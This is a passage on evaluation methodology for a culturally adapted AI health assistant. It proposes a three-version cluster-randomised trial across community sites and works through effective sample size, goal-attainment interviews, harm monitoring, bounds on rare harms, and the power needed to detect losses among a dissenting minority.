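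The models in these experiments are now outdated, and newer ones may answer more consistently. Khan and colleagues still see some value in such tests, and recommend that researchers announce their methods in advance and try to disprove their own results. The association's developer can do this with little effort. If reversing the answer options moves the assistant's score from 62 to 74, a five-point rise after training is not evidence that the training worked. The training has probably changed something if the rise holds across ten versions of the test.

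Even a stable score does not measure whether people benefit. The experiments with Community Alignment, VASTU, PLURAL and CCBench all ended when a model produced an answer, before anyone had acted on it. Users can also give high ratings to a system with serious faults, as they did with the Myna chatbot.

### A trial for the assistant

To measure benefit, the developer has to give different versions of the assistant to comparable people and see what happens to them. Three versions would separate the possible reasons for an improvement:

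- **Generic:** an ordinary model with no changes.
- **Informed:** the same model with good support for both languages and correct facts about local clinics.
- **Aligned:** the informed version, with the community's policies, tone and values added.

If the aligned version outperforms the generic one but not the informed one, the improvement probably came from the languages and local facts. The aligned version has to outperform the informed one to show that alignment to the community's values and manner helped. The trials of adapted therapy rarely allowed this comparison. The developer should also keep all three versions fixed during the trial, since an update to the underlying model could alter the results halfway through.

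The developer could assign versions to whole sites, such as branches, language classes and community centres, instead of to individuals. Individual assignment is easy in software, but members talk to one another. A brother and sister with different versions would compare answers when deciding what to tell their mother, and each would then have used both. With three versions and 30 sites of 50 users, each version goes to ten sites, so comparing two versions involves 20 sites and 1,000 users.

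Those 1,000 users provide less information than 1,000 unconnected people. Users at one site may share a helpful volunteer, a nearby clinic or a bad internet connection, which makes their results more alike. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this similarity, from 0 for none to 1 if everyone at a site has the same result. With n users in sites of m people each,

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

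Even a ρ as small as 0.02 makes the denominator 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so the 1,000 users give as much information as about 505 independent ones.

| Arrangement (ρ = 0.02) | Users | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 sites of 50 | 1,000 | 505 |
| 20 sites of 100 | 2,000 | 671 |
| 40 sites of 25 | 1,000 | 676 |

Spreading the same users over twice as many sites helps as much as recruiting 1,000 more users at the original sites. With only 20 sites, the effective sample cannot exceed 1,000 (20 / 0.02), however many users join. Thom and colleagues planned for 175 patients in each group without allowing for clustering, and they had only four practices.

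The main result is the share of users who manage to do what they wanted help with. Before users learn which version they will get, an interviewer asks each of them what that is. The daughter might want to find out how much her mother would like to know. Another member might want to understand a new prescription or find a dentist who speaks her language. Four weeks later, and again after six months, someone who does not know which version each user had asks whether they managed it.

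Interviewing users lets them define benefit for themselves, and it works for people who disagree about values. To assess cultural safety, the interviewer should also ask whether the assistant made users feel they had to hide or defend who they are. Users may be pleased with wrong advice, so the developer should check it against the facts where possible. For example, if a user asked about a medicine, a pharmacist could ask her to explain how she takes it.

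A conversation can affect people who weren't part of it. The mother has the most at stake in the daughter's question, but an interviewer can't simply call her, because the call might reveal her diagnosis. The developer can instead ask the daughter whether anyone found out what her mother wanted to be told, and should report the answer as second-hand evidence.

Follow-up needs as much care as recruitment. Interviewers should phone people in both languages instead of relying on a written form, and should make an extra effort to reach users who stopped using the assistant. If the analysis leaves those users out, a version that drives away the people it offends will look better than it is.

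To check for harm, interviewers should ask all users, in private, whether they put off seeing a doctor, acted on advice that turned out to be wrong, felt stereotyped, or had a relative find out something they wanted to keep to themselves. Independent reviewers should see these answers during the trial and have the power to stop it.

A trial of this size cannot rule out rare harms. If none of n people is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. If 500 people used the aligned version and none was seriously harmed, the rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, or 120 of the association's 20,000 members. Clustering makes the estimate less certain. The association would have to keep collecting reports of harm after the release.

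**Dissenting members.** An average can hide harm to a minority. Suppose the aligned version urges people to find out what a patient wants to know. Compared with the informed version, it raises the share of users who achieve their goals by 20 percentage points among most members, but lowers it by 15 points among the 20 per cent who would rather let the family decide. The overall result is

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 15 = +13 points.

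If about half of all users achieve their goals, the margin of error on this comparison is about nine points either way, so the trial would be a clear success. But only about 200 participants, ten at each site, would be from the minority, and the margin of error for them is about 15 points. Their loss could be anywhere from zero to 30 points, so the developer might dismiss it as chance.

The developer should therefore ask about members' views before the trial and recruit extra people from the minority. About 31 at each site would reduce the margin of error for this group to ten points. The association should also decide in advance how large a loss it would accept for the group, because a board that has already seen a pleasing average will be tempted to accept a larger one.

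Such a trial takes months, and by the end the developer may want to move to a newer model. The association can't repeat the trial for every update, but it can use the first one to find out which cheaper measures to trust. The developer should record benchmark scores, expert reviews and users' ratings for the same conversations, then check which were higher for the people who achieved their goals. If users' ratings were higher for those people but benchmark scores were not, the association should judge the next version by the ratings and save the money for another trial when the assistant's advice changes substantially.
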